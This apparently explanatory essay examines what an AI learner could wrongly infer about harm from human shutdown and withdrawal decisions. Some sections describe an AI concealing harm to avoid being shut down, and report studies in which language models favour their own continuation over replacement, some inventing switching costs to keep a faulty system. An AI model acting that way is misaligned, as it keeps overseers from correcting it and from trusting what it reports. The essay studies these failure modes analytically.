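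Two governments can agree on every fact about DeepSeek and still have good reason to differ on whether to restrict it. Suppose both think that using the app brings a benefit of 1 and a 5% chance that China obtains sensitive data. For Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, the harm from such a leak might be 100, while for a distant country with no such dispute it might be 5. The expected harm is then 5 for Taiwan and 0.25 for the other country, so Taiwan should ban the app and the other country should keep it. Drug regulators sometimes differ for similar reasons.

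Countries can differ in their values as well as in their exposure to a harm. People in Indonesia may consider a sexualised image of a real person a more serious harm than people elsewhere do, and the person pictured may suffer more as a result. An AI learning from shutdown decisions would leave those people out of its estimate of harm if it dismissed the Indonesian block as noise.

A learner can underestimate harm if it wrongly assumes that a system is equally harmful in every country. Suppose that ten countries consider the same system and three block it. As in the example of 1,000 systems, each country stops 60% of harmful systems and 20% of harmless ones. A learner that makes this assumption will treat the other seven countries' decisions as strong evidence of safety, and its estimate of the chance of harm will fall from 10% to about 2%. If harm instead varies independently from country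 to country, the estimate should be 25% in each country that blocked the system and about 5% in each of the others.

Some disagreements between governments are not evidence about harm. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, its neighbours had the same data protection law and presumably similar exposure. Most likely, the Garante was just quicker to act. California's government formed a partnership with Anthropic in June 2026, as Chakraborty (2026) reports in *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI*, while the Pentagon was defending its exclusion of the company in court. A state government has less use for autonomous weapons, but California's governor and the president are also political opponents.

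Countries also do not decide independently. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that OpenAI extended some of the changes Italy had demanded to users in the rest of Europe, and a few to people outside it. Other regulators then had less reason to block ChatGPT. A learner would be wrong to treat their inaction as evidence that Italy's block was unnecessary, because the inaction was a result of the block.

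Comparing one government's decisions over time avoids several of these problems, because its laws, values and exposure change slowly. Malaysia allowed Grok, blocked it when the images spread, and allowed it again once there were limits on making them, so its decisions followed Grok's behaviour. The Pentagon used Claude for more than a year with the two restrictions in place, and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance during that time. The model didn't become more dangerous in the last week of February 2026, when the Pentagon decided to remove it.

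## What would an uncertain learner wrongly infer?

If the records included the cause of every shutdown, a learner could disregard the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude and count the blocks on Grok as evidence of harm. Usually it has to infer the cause, using some assumption about how people's decisions follow from their values. If that assumption is false, the learner has a misspecified human model and may draw confident but wrong conclusions from accurate records.

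### An example with publicity

Take 1,000 systems again, a tenth of them harmful. A fifth of them attract bad publicity, which for now has nothing to do with harm. People make these decisions:

| System | Number | Chance of shutdown | Shut down | Left running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, publicised | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 2 |
| Harmful, quiet | 80 | 0.3 | 24 | 56 |
| Harmless, publicised | 180 | 0.6 | 108 | 72 |
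| Harmless, quiet | 720 | 0.05 | 36 | 684 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 186 | 814 |

Of the 186 systems that people stop, 42 are harmful, so a learner that observes a shutdown but has no data on publicity should put the chance of harm at 23%. If it has that data, it should put the chance at 14% (18 of 126) for publicised systems and 40% (24 of 60) for quiet ones. The chance is lower for publicised systems because bad press leads people to stop many harmless ones too. The likelihood ratio of a shutdown is 1.5 for publicised systems and 6 for quiet ones.

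Now suppose the learner assumes that people judge correctly 95% of the time, so that they stop 95% of harmful systems and 5% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, it puts the chance of harm after a shutdown at

0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 68%

This is three times the correct figure, although the arithmetic is right. The whole error comes from the assumption about people.

### Retirement as harm, survival as approval

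The 95% assumption misleads the learner most when people retire a model for reasons other than harm. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says Opus 3 was the company's "most aligned model to date" when it came out in March 2024. Anthropic retired it anyway, citing cost. The learner would put the chance that Opus 3 was harmful at 68% and expect about 14 of the 20 retired Claude versions to be harmful. Because developers eventually retire nearly every model, it should have kept its initial estimate of 10%, or two of the 20.

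The learner might then look for what the retired models had in common, and mistake the habits of older models for things people object to. Anthropic describes Opus 3 as prone to philosophical monologues, lists these among the traits that endeared it to users, and kept it available to paying customers partly because of those traits. If newer models are terser, the learner could still wrongly conclude that people found monologues harmful.

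Routine retirements also leave many traces. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports 5,139 changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that moved software off retired models. The search terms used to find them included "deprecated", "retired" and "shutdown". A learner that collected shutdowns by keyword would pick up thousands of scheduled replacements along with the withdrawals over harm. Even among discontinued drugs, safety was the main reason in only 22% of cases.

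The learner makes the opposite mistake about systems that people leave running. It estimates a 0.6% chance that such a system is harmful, when the correct figure is 7%. It would expect about 5 harmful systems among the 814 left running, but there are 58.

Nearly all of those 58 are quiet. Among quiet survivors the chance of harm is about 8%, barely below the 10% the learner started with, because people rarely stop a quiet system, harmful or not. Among publicised survivors it is about 3%. In this example, a system that has survived a scandal is less likely to be harmful than one that nobody has complained about. That wouldn't hold for a product like Grok, because its owner had strong commercial reasons to keep it.

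### Avoiding attention instead of harm

People in the example shut down 63% of publicised systems and 7.5% of unpublicised ones. They shut down 42% of harmful systems and 16% of harmless ones. Publicity predicts a shutdown much better than harm does, so a learner could easily conclude that people mainly want to prevent publicity.

The formula from Jeon and colleagues leads to exactly this conclusion. Turned round to give d, the benefit of stopping, it becomes

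d = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the chance of a shutdown. With β set at 1, publicity adds 3.0 to 3.3 units to the benefit, and harm adds only 1.8 to 2.1. So even a learner that could see which systems were harmful would infer that people mind publicity more than harm.

An AI that acted on this inference would become secretive. A harmful, publicised system has a 90% chance of shutdown. That chance would fall to 60% if the system became harmless, and to 30% if it stayed harmful but kept out of the news. An AI that took shutdowns as its guide to what people want would therefore gain twice as much by hiding the harm as by ending it. If every harmful system hid its harm, people would shut down 30 of the 100 instead of 42, and the learner would count the drop as an improvement.

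This AI needn't care about its own survival. It may sincerely be trying to serve people and have misunderstood what they were objecting to.

### Generalising from famous chatbots

Most writing about shutdowns concerns a few well-known products. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, notes that research on discontinued models still centres on particular cases.

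A learner that had seen only publicised systems would learn that a shutdown has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If it then applied that ratio to a quiet system, such as a hospital's scheduling software, it would underestimate the chance of harm whether or not people shut the system down. It would put the chance at 14% instead of 40% after a shutdown, and at 3% instead of 8% if people left the system running.

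The learner might also form too narrow an idea of harm. Operators withdrew Tay, Galactica and Tessa because of the text these systems produced. If the learner equated harm with offensive or false text, it could overlook a system like robodebt, where the harm lay in the sums it demanded.

### When publicity follows harm

So far publicity has been unrelated to harm, but real systems often get into the news because they are harmful, as Tessa did with its dieting advice. Suppose 65% of harmful systems and 15% of harmless ones attract bad publicity. A fifth of all systems still get it, and people respond to each kind of system as before.

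| What the learner sees | Chance of harm if publicity is unrelated to harm | Chance of harm if publicity follows harm |
|---|---|---|
| A shutdown | 23% | 37% |
| A shutdown of a publicised system | 14% | 42% |
| A shutdown of a quiet system | 40% | 22% |
| A system left running | 7% | 4% |

The order of the two middle rows has reversed. The shutdown itself is as informative as before, with a ratio of 1.5 for publicised systems and 6 for quiet ones. But publicity is now evidence of harm too, with a ratio of 4.3. A learner that had decided to discount publicised shutdowns as overreactions would give too little weight to its best evidence of harm.

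The learner can't easily tell which of these worlds it is in, because people stop 186 systems in one and about 188 in the other. To tell them apart, it would need a way to identify harmful systems that didn't depend on the news or the shutdowns. Without one, it has to assume how publicity and harm are related, and that assumption determines whether press coverage of a shutdown makes the system look safer or more dangerous.

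### The cost of a wrong model

A learner with a bad enough model of people would do better to ignore shutdowns altogether. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found this in experiments with simulated people. The experiments used simulations because nobody can look up what a real person wants and check a program's answer against it.

Researchers built eight kinds of irrationality into simulated people. For instance, some cared only about the near future, and others overestimated their control over chance events. A program tried to infer which of 64 possible sets of preferences each person had from how they acted in small, randomly generated worlds. When the program was built on the wrong assumption that people are rational apart from random mistakes, its estimates could be worse than the ones it started with.

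Chan and colleagues scored the program by log loss, which measures how surprised a learner is, on average, by the truth. Applied to the 1,000 systems with publicity unrelated to harm, the score comes out as follows:

| Learner | Log loss in bits (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ignores shutdowns | 0.47 |
| Knows how often people stop harmful and harmless systems | 0.44 |
| Also knows which systems were publicised | 0.43 |
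| Assumes 95% accuracy | 0.70 |

Most of the last learner's loss comes from the 58 harmful systems that people left running, because it gave each a very high probability of being safe. The other rows show that even a perfect reading of these decisions removes less than a tenth of the uncertainty.

Chan and colleagues found that the program often did much better if it knew the type of irrationality, even if it misjudged the degree. The same is true here. Suppose the learner knows that publicity makes people more likely to stop a system, but has to guess the rates. It thinks people stop 80% of harmful systems and 50% of harmless ones when the systems are publicised, and 50% and 10% when they are quiet. After a shutdown, it would put the chance of harm at 15% if the system was publicised and 36% if it was quiet, close to the correct 14% and 40%.

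Chan and colleagues also found that irrational people can reveal more than rational ones, provided the learner understands their irrationality. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, while a short-sighted driver who liked speed left the road to overtake. Observing the most short-sighted driver removed about half of the program's uncertainty about what the driver wanted, compared with almost none for the most far-sighted driver. The cautious retailer who sensibly removed every AI toy is like the far-sighted driver. A retailer that panicked over the worst toys and forgot the rest might protect children less well, but its decisions would give the learner more information about which toys were dangerous.

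### Small errors in the model

The 95% assumption is badly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model is good enough.

Hong and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner can be very wrong about what a person wants even if its model predicts that person's behavior almost exactly. Such a person could exist for any set of observed choices from a continuous range of actions, and the error can be arbitrarily large if the range of possible wants is wide enough. To construct the person, they change the model's predictions only at the exact actions the learner happened to observe. They think real people are unlikely to differ from a model in this way.

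They also prove a more reassuring result. If θ\* stands for what the person really wants and θ̃ for what the learner infers, then under certain assumptions

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred wants. D measures how far the learner's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving D halves the limit on the error. The constant c comes from the main assumption, called strong log-concavity, and is larger when choices depend more sharply on wants. Roughly, the assumption requires that people don't switch to an option's rival as they come to value the option more. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla after coming to like chocolate even more.

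Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people in grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The learner had to work out where each player was trying to land. Its error shrank as its model of the players improved, and small errors in the model never led to badly wrong conclusions.

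It is less clear that institutions satisfy the assumption that a shutdown becomes steadily more likely as harm increases. Carmakers took longer to recall cars with severe defects, so the chance of a recall within a given month may fall as the defect gets worse. If so, the limit on the error might not apply. Even if it did, it wouldn't help the learner in the example much, because that learner expects people to stop 95% of harmful systems but they stop 42%.

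### Options that people didn't have

A learner can also go wrong by misjudging which options people were choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only the peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot sees a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf and assumes the shopper considered it. It concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

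Choosing a shutdown over milder measures can be a sign of serious harm, but a learner may be wrong about which measures were available. If it thinks Indonesia could have threatened xAI with a large fine, as Britain could, it will wrongly infer from the block on Grok that Indonesia judged no fine would be enough.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across grids that contained lava, while a robot made mistakes about which routes the people had considered. For each of five kinds of mistake, they measured how much worse the robot then performed. The median loss was zero for every kind, so the mistakes often did no damage. But one kind had an average loss of 2.1, about nine times that of the next worst, and in one case the loss reached 24.7.

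The robot can infer the opposite of the truth when it imagines an excellent option that the person didn't have and overlooks an option that the person did have. This is because the person's choice can then be the worst one on the robot's list.

The same could happen with a government system. Suppose a state agency discovers that its algorithm for allocating home care is harmful. It can keep the algorithm, or switch it off and leave people without care until it finds another method, which was roughly the difficulty in Arkansas. It keeps the algorithm. The learner wrongly assumes that a safe replacement was available and that switching off wouldn't have interrupted anyone's care. It therefore infers that the agency chose a harmful option over a good one and doesn't mind the harm.

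Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume people had a wide range of options, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. If the learner had considered that the alternative might be no care at all, the agency's choice would not have looked like the worst one available.

### Separating values from mistakes

Seeing more examples of people's behaviour wouldn't be enough for a learner to avoid these mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can't work out both people's values and their irrationality from behaviour alone.

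"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits a person into a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and accounts for all of the person's mistakes. The learner sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour. For example, OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o fits a company that dislikes sycophancy and acts sensibly. It fits equally well a company that loves sycophancy and always does the opposite of what it wants, or a company that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

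Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest theory that fits, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out the absurd ones. They measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe it. The company that wants nothing is very simple to describe, since the description needs only the company's behaviour. The company that does everything in reverse is about as simple as the sensible one, because its description adds only two minus signs. A realistic account of a human being, with the usual biases, is longer than the absurd theories. The argument depends partly on the choice of programming language, and they state it for "reasonable" languages without defining the term precisely.

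Two more plausible theories pose a bigger problem for shutdown decisions. The four shutdown rates in the publicity example could come from people who want only to prevent harm but overreact to headlines, or from people who dislike headlines for their own sake and respond to them rationally. An AI should ignore publicity if the first theory is right and try to avoid it if the second is. Even a million more decisions at the same rates would not show which theory is right, because both fit those rates equally well.

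The learner therefore needs an assumption that it can't get from the record, for example, that fear of bad press is a weakness rather than a value. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and point out that people regularly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. Hong and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that a learner with the correct model of people would find a single right answer.

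### Interruptions that distort learning

The errors described so far are mistakes about what people want. A shutdown can also distort learning in a machine that isn't trying to infer anything about people, because the shutdown changes which actions earn a reward.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it gets no reward. Outdoor trips therefore average a reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. But the person wanted to keep the robot out of the rain and still wanted the boxes brought in.

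Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to keep the robot from learning about interruptions at all. They call a machine safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some existing methods already have this property. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the robot will do the best possible thing next, so a forced stop doesn't count against the action. Sarsa, another common method, uses whatever the robot actually did next, including stops that people imposed. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes this. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, have the same weakness as Sarsa.

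Even Q-learning needs enough uninterrupted experience. If people stopped the robot every time it went outside, it would never learn what the boxes were worth. So people have to let it carry on sometimes, at least early in training.

Safe interruptibility prevents the false lesson about going outside, but it also prevents any true lesson the shutdowns might contain. That makes sense for Orseau and Armstrong because they assume the designers have already specified the task correctly. An uncertain learner assumes the opposite, so it needs the evidence. It also can't simply delete the interrupted cases from its data, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce a bias too. If the learner in the publicity example deleted every stopped system, it would conclude that 7% of systems are harmful, when the true share is 10%.

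### Missing outcomes

A learner can correct some of its mistakes by waiting to see the outcomes. Suppose it eventually observes all the harm done by the 814 running systems. The learner that assumed 95% accuracy expected about 5 harmful systems but finds 58, so it knows that it trusted people's approval too much.

The learner gets no such correction for the 186 systems that people stopped. It thinks about two-thirds of them were harmful, but the true number could be anything from none to all 186. Harmful systems could therefore make up anywhere from 5.8% to 24.4% of the original thousand. The likelihood ratio of a shutdown could be anything from zero upwards, so the learner can't tell from these outcomes alone whether a shutdown is evidence of harm or of safety.

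The error can also reinforce itself. If people consult the learner when deciding what to stop next, it will advise them to stop anything that resembles the systems they stopped before. Each new shutdown removes another chance to discover that such systems were harmless.

Sometimes there is indirect evidence. Asthma deaths fell after New Zealand removed fenoterol, and people who still use Opus 3 can report what it does. But the record may not even show that a system existed. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which draws on developers' retirement schedules, found that Google's page no longer listed the models Google had retired before November 2025, including the Gemini 1.5 family.

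### What language models make of a shutdown

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether today's language models draw these wrong inferences about harm when people shut down a system or replace the model's predecessor. Existing tests mostly measure whether models avoid shutdown.

In some experiments, a shutdown can't be evidence of anything. In a game from *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a model picks a number from 1 to 3 and earns that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown as a penalty. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between "keep" and "stop", and cautions that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

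A model that accepts shutdown may also be obeying without inferring that anything was wrong. Thorstad describes telling a dog to drop something it has picked up on a walk. The dog wants to eat it, but prefers to drop it once told to. It can obey without concluding that the thing was bad for it. Thorstad's claim that a shutdown request is a credible warning of catastrophe holds only if the model infers the danger as well as obeying.

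The closest test comes from Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company might replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. They counted how often a model favored its own role both times, choosing to keep the old system in the first role and to replace it in the second. The rate was 78% for a version of Grok 4, 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

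In one variant, the old system was a known security risk that produced malicious or vulnerable code more often than its replacement. A model that treated harm as a serious reason for shutdown should have been more willing to accept replacement. Of the six models tested, three reversed themselves less often than in the original scenarios and three did so more often, with reversal rates between 31% and 78%. Some invented switching costs to justify keeping the faulty system.

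A low rate doesn't prove that a model weighs the reasons well. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' names and scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to its own replacement, sometimes by models with lower scores. It may have been deferring to any challenger. A model that did this would be easy to replace, but its agreement would be little evidence that it understood why people wanted to replace it.

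Models may doubt that a shutdown notice is real. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a version of Schlatter's test with maths problems, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the shutdown straight away in only 7% of runs. In a third of the other runs, it considered in its written reasoning whether the notice was part of the real puzzle. A model that thinks a shutdown is part of a puzzle has no reason to infer anything about harm. Researchers at the University of California have also suggested that models that protect other models from shutdown may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). Such a model would see the shutdown itself as the harm, and might never consider what the shutdown was meant to prevent.

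Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 3 about their retirement. Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with its retirement and hoped people would use what they had learned from it to build better systems. It doesn't seem to have taken retirement as a judgment on its conduct, but Anthropic had first told it how users had responded to it. A model that knew only that it was being switched off might have drawn a different conclusion.

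## Could shutdown decisions be made more informative?

An AI that looks up why people shut a system down usually finds only a date and a sentence of explanation. People could give it better evidence by recording their reasons more fully, deciding in advance what would make them shut a system down, or publishing what they know about the harm whether or not they shut it down. Medicine has done all three for decades, so there is some evidence of how well they work. An AI could also make better use of the existing records.

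### How the FDA decides why a drug was withdrawn

After a company stops selling a drug in the United States, the FDA can decide for itself at any time whether the reason was safety or effectiveness (eCFR, *Determination of reasons for voluntary withdrawal of a listed drug*). It must decide if approved generic copies are already on sale, if anyone petitions it to, or before it approves a generic copy that relies on the withdrawn drug. If it finds that either was the reason, it publishes a notice and removes the drug from the list that makers of generics can refer to.

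This works partly because someone other than the seller wants an answer. *How Often Does FDA Withdraw Drugs Using Discontinuation Petitions?* (Gaffney, 2015) explains that the rule keeps companies from withdrawing an old drug just to block generic copies while they sell a newer, patented version. A generic manufacturer has a motive to petition, and a petition must include all the petitioner's evidence about why the drug was withdrawn.

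Of 215 notices that the lawyer Kurt Karst found, only 11 (5%) gave safety or effectiveness as the reason for a drug's withdrawal. Generic manufacturers presumably ask about drugs they expect to be allowed to sell, so the share among all withdrawn drugs is probably higher. The decision can also come very late. A form of the asthma drug Intal left the market in 1995, and the petition about it arrived in 2013, according to a notice in the Federal Register.

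Companies sometimes benefit from a finding of harm. Gaffney notes that some drugmakers have used this process to remove their original drugs after winning approval for versions that are harder to abuse. If the FDA agrees that the original was unsafe, rivals can't copy it. An AI developer could likewise exaggerate the dangers of an old model to move customers to a new one, so a learner shouldn't assume that companies only understate harm.

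A regulator could make similar decisions about withdrawn AI systems. But for most chatbots, no regulator has records comparable to the approval file the FDA has for every drug.

### Why clinical trials stop

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical trials, has had a "Why Study Stopped?" field since February 2007. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* describes the field as optional and limited to 160 characters, and says safety reasons were often hard to tell from effectiveness reasons in the entries. According to Open Targets (2024), a research partnership, a reason is now required for stopped trials.

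Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, trained a language model to classify the reasons 28,561 clinical trials were stopped. The most common reason was that too few patients had enrolled (37%). Only 977 trials (3.4%) stopped over safety or side effects, and 2,197 (7.7%) stopped because the drug didn't seem to work well enough.

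They then checked the stated reasons against evidence that the people running the trials didn't control. A drug usually acts on the product of a particular gene. If variants of that gene affect who gets the disease, the drug has a better chance of working. If the stated reasons are accurate, trials that stopped because the drug wasn't working should have less of this genetic support than other trials, while trials that stopped because of COVID-19 should have about the same amount as other trials.

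That is what Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found. The odds of genetic support were 39% lower for trials stopped over poor results, while trials stopped by the pandemic showed no such link. But trials reportedly stopped for low enrolment also had weaker genetic support, which the researchers had not expected. They suspect that some sponsors had lost confidence in the drug, whatever reason they gave. The stated reason could still be true, since weak science may itself cause low enrolment if it makes doctors reluctant to put patients into the trial.

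Researchers could check AI retirements the same way. If models retired "for capacity" do worse on independent safety tests than models of the same age that stayed in service, capacity probably isn't the whole reason. The check requires a measure of harm that the developer didn't use to choose its explanation.

### Bexxar's "marketing reasons"

The reason given for withdrawing a product can be true and still leave out a lot, as it did with Bexxar. The drug combined an antibody with radioactive iodine to treat a type of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. In August 2013, GlaxoSmithKline (2013) announced that it would stop selling Bexxar the following February because few patients used it and other treatments were available. Gaffney (2014), in *Is a Drug Unsafe or Just Unprofitable?*, attributes the withdrawal to "marketing reasons".

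The cancer researcher Vinay Prasad questioned whether the reason was purely commercial. Gaffney reports that he pointed out that no trial had shown Bexxar to lengthen the lives of the patients it was approved for. The company was supposed to compare it with rituximab, the standard treatment, but too few patients enrolled. A similar trial found no advantage in 2011. The risks were better documented, and 10% of patients in the early trials developed leukaemia or a related bone marrow disease.

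But the 2011 result can't explain most of the drug's decline. According to Xconomy's *Why Good Drugs Sometimes Fail* (2013), use of Bexxar peaked in 2006 and sales then fell by 30% a year, until fewer than 75 Americans received it in 2012. Cancer doctors earned money by giving rituximab in their own clinics, but had to refer patients elsewhere for Bexxar. Some doctors complained that Medicare paid too little for it, and snowstorms in Canada sometimes delayed the radioactive ingredient. Anas Younes, a lymphoma specialist who told Xconomy it was "a shame" to lose the drug, thought the referral problem was exaggerated and partly blamed a muddled programme of trials.

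Low sales can also reflect what doctors think of a drug. RAPS's *Study finds use of cancer medications declines* describes research on four cancer drugs whose use fell after trials failed to confirm that they worked, in some cases long before the approval was formally withdrawn. If a company then drops such a drug for lack of sales, its commercial reason partly reflects doctors' medical judgment. A learner that treated every commercial withdrawal as unrelated to harm would lose that information.

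Even now, it would be hard to choose the right label for Bexxar. In *Treatment of Follicular Lymphoma With CHOP and Anti-CD20 Therapy*, Shadman, LeBlanc and colleagues (2026) followed the patients from the 2011 comparison for a median of 15.5 years. All had received chemotherapy plus either Bexxar or rituximab.

| After 15 years | Bexxar | Rituximab |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | 67% | 73% |
| Alive without the cancer having progressed | 47% | 34% |
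| Died of leukaemia or a related disease | 4.4% | 1.2% |

The difference in survival could easily be due to chance, but the difference in progression probably isn't. After two years that difference was still small, at 80% against 76%, according to *Theranostics in Hematooncology*. The leukaemia figures are based on few deaths. The patients in the trial had not been treated before, whereas the FDA first approved Bexxar for people whose cancer had got worse despite rituximab. The trial therefore doesn't show whether those people lost a useful drug.

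The FDA left a clearer record of a smaller decision. In 2004 it approved Bexxar for a second group of patients on the condition that the company verify the benefit. The Federal Register's *GlaxoSmithKline LLC; Withdrawal of Approval of the Indication for Treatment of Patients* (2013) explains that the agency asked the company to give up this use because the company had not completed the required study. A learner can therefore tell that the benefit was unproven, which doesn't mean the drug was harmful or useless. Records of AI shutdowns also need an "unproven" category, which would fit the removal of AI toys that nobody had proved safe.

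### Liability and candour

A company that admits it withdrew a product because of harm gives injured customers something to use in court, and this could affect the reasons companies record. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, 100 of them harmful, people stop 60 harmful and 180 harmless systems because they are worried about harm. They retire another 12 harmful and 216 harmless systems to save money. Each company records either "harm" or "cost" as its reason.

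| What companies do | Chance of harm if the reason is "harm" | Chance of harm if the reason is "cost" |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the real reason | 25% | 5% |
| Disguise half of all stops over harm as cost | 25% | 12% |
| Disguise half if the system really is harmful, a tenth if not | 16% | 15% |
| Disguise three-quarters if the system really is harmful, a tenth if not | 8% | 20% |

If companies disguise their reasons at random, an admission of harm is as informative as it would be without any disguise. Liability makes the disguise selective, because a company with real victims has more to lose by being candid. At moderate levels of selective disguise, the learner can infer almost nothing from the recorded reason. At higher levels, "cost" becomes stronger evidence of harm than an admission of harm.

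Nobody knows which row best describes AI companies. But lawsuits and official investigations can also reveal what companies withhold. Kesselheim (2007) reports that New York's attorney general found GlaxoSmithKline had not published trial data linking its antidepressant paroxetine to a higher risk of suicide in adolescents. The company argued that federal law restricted what it could say because the FDA had not approved the drug for that age group. Liability may therefore make a company's first explanation of a shutdown less reliable but lead to a more reliable one later, so a learner should be ready to revise its view years afterwards.

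The law can partly protect candour. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't use a repair made after the injury to prove that the company was negligent. This protects the decision to fix a product more than the explanation, since many courts still admit a company's own investigation of what went wrong. Aviation law goes further and bars people suing for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence. Similar protection for AI companies would probably produce franker reports, but could also make it harder for victims to prove their cases.

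### Thresholds set in advance

People who commit to a stopping rule before they see any results have less room to invent a reason afterwards. Many clinical trials have such rules, and an independent committee often monitors the results and advises the sponsor when to stop.

Suppose researchers will stop a trial if at least 5 of the first 20 patients have a severe reaction. Each patient has a 10% chance of such a reaction if the drug is safe and a 30% chance if it is harmful. The researchers would then stop 76% of trials of harmful drugs and 4% of trials of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 18. If one drug in ten is harmful, a stop raises the chance that the drug is harmful to 66%, and carrying on lowers it to about 3%. Anyone can work this out before the first patient enrols. With product recalls, a learner has to guess how often harmful products are recalled and how often safe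 ones are.

A stopping rule needs to account for repeated checks of the results. Five checks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a combined risk of about 14%, so statisticians require stronger evidence at each check. Trials stopped for harm also tend to overstate it, because they stop when the results look worst.

Few trials stop on a monitoring committee's advice. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* covers 312 discontinued drug trials in mainland China. Of these, 11 ended on a committee's advice, mainly over serious safety concerns. Another 84 ended for commercial or strategic reasons, to which a safety rule doesn't apply.

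The thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks work less well as stopping rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original policy's promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

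In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In other cases it "would strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

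Both conditions depend on competitors as well as on the model. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic could go ahead with a dangerous model without breaking its commitment, so a learner can't conclude that a model is safe because Anthropic didn't pause. The policy also doesn't explain the delay that Anthropic announced in November, which Amodei presented as one of several voluntary steps towards the AI legislation he wants.

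OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. In effect, OpenAI must pause work on a Critical model if the safeguards aren't ready, though its management makes the final decision.

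On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. But the company also cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason, so even here a learner can't attribute the pause to the threshold alone.

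Astra also shows that these thresholds measure what a model can do rather than the harm it causes. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. A model can meet the threshold and still do little damage if its safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI has a separate rule that is closer to a trial's. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Because doubt leads to a pause, the rule will stop some harmless activity. A pause is therefore weaker evidence of harm than it would be if staff had to prove a breach first, but a decision to continue after an alert is stronger evidence of safety.

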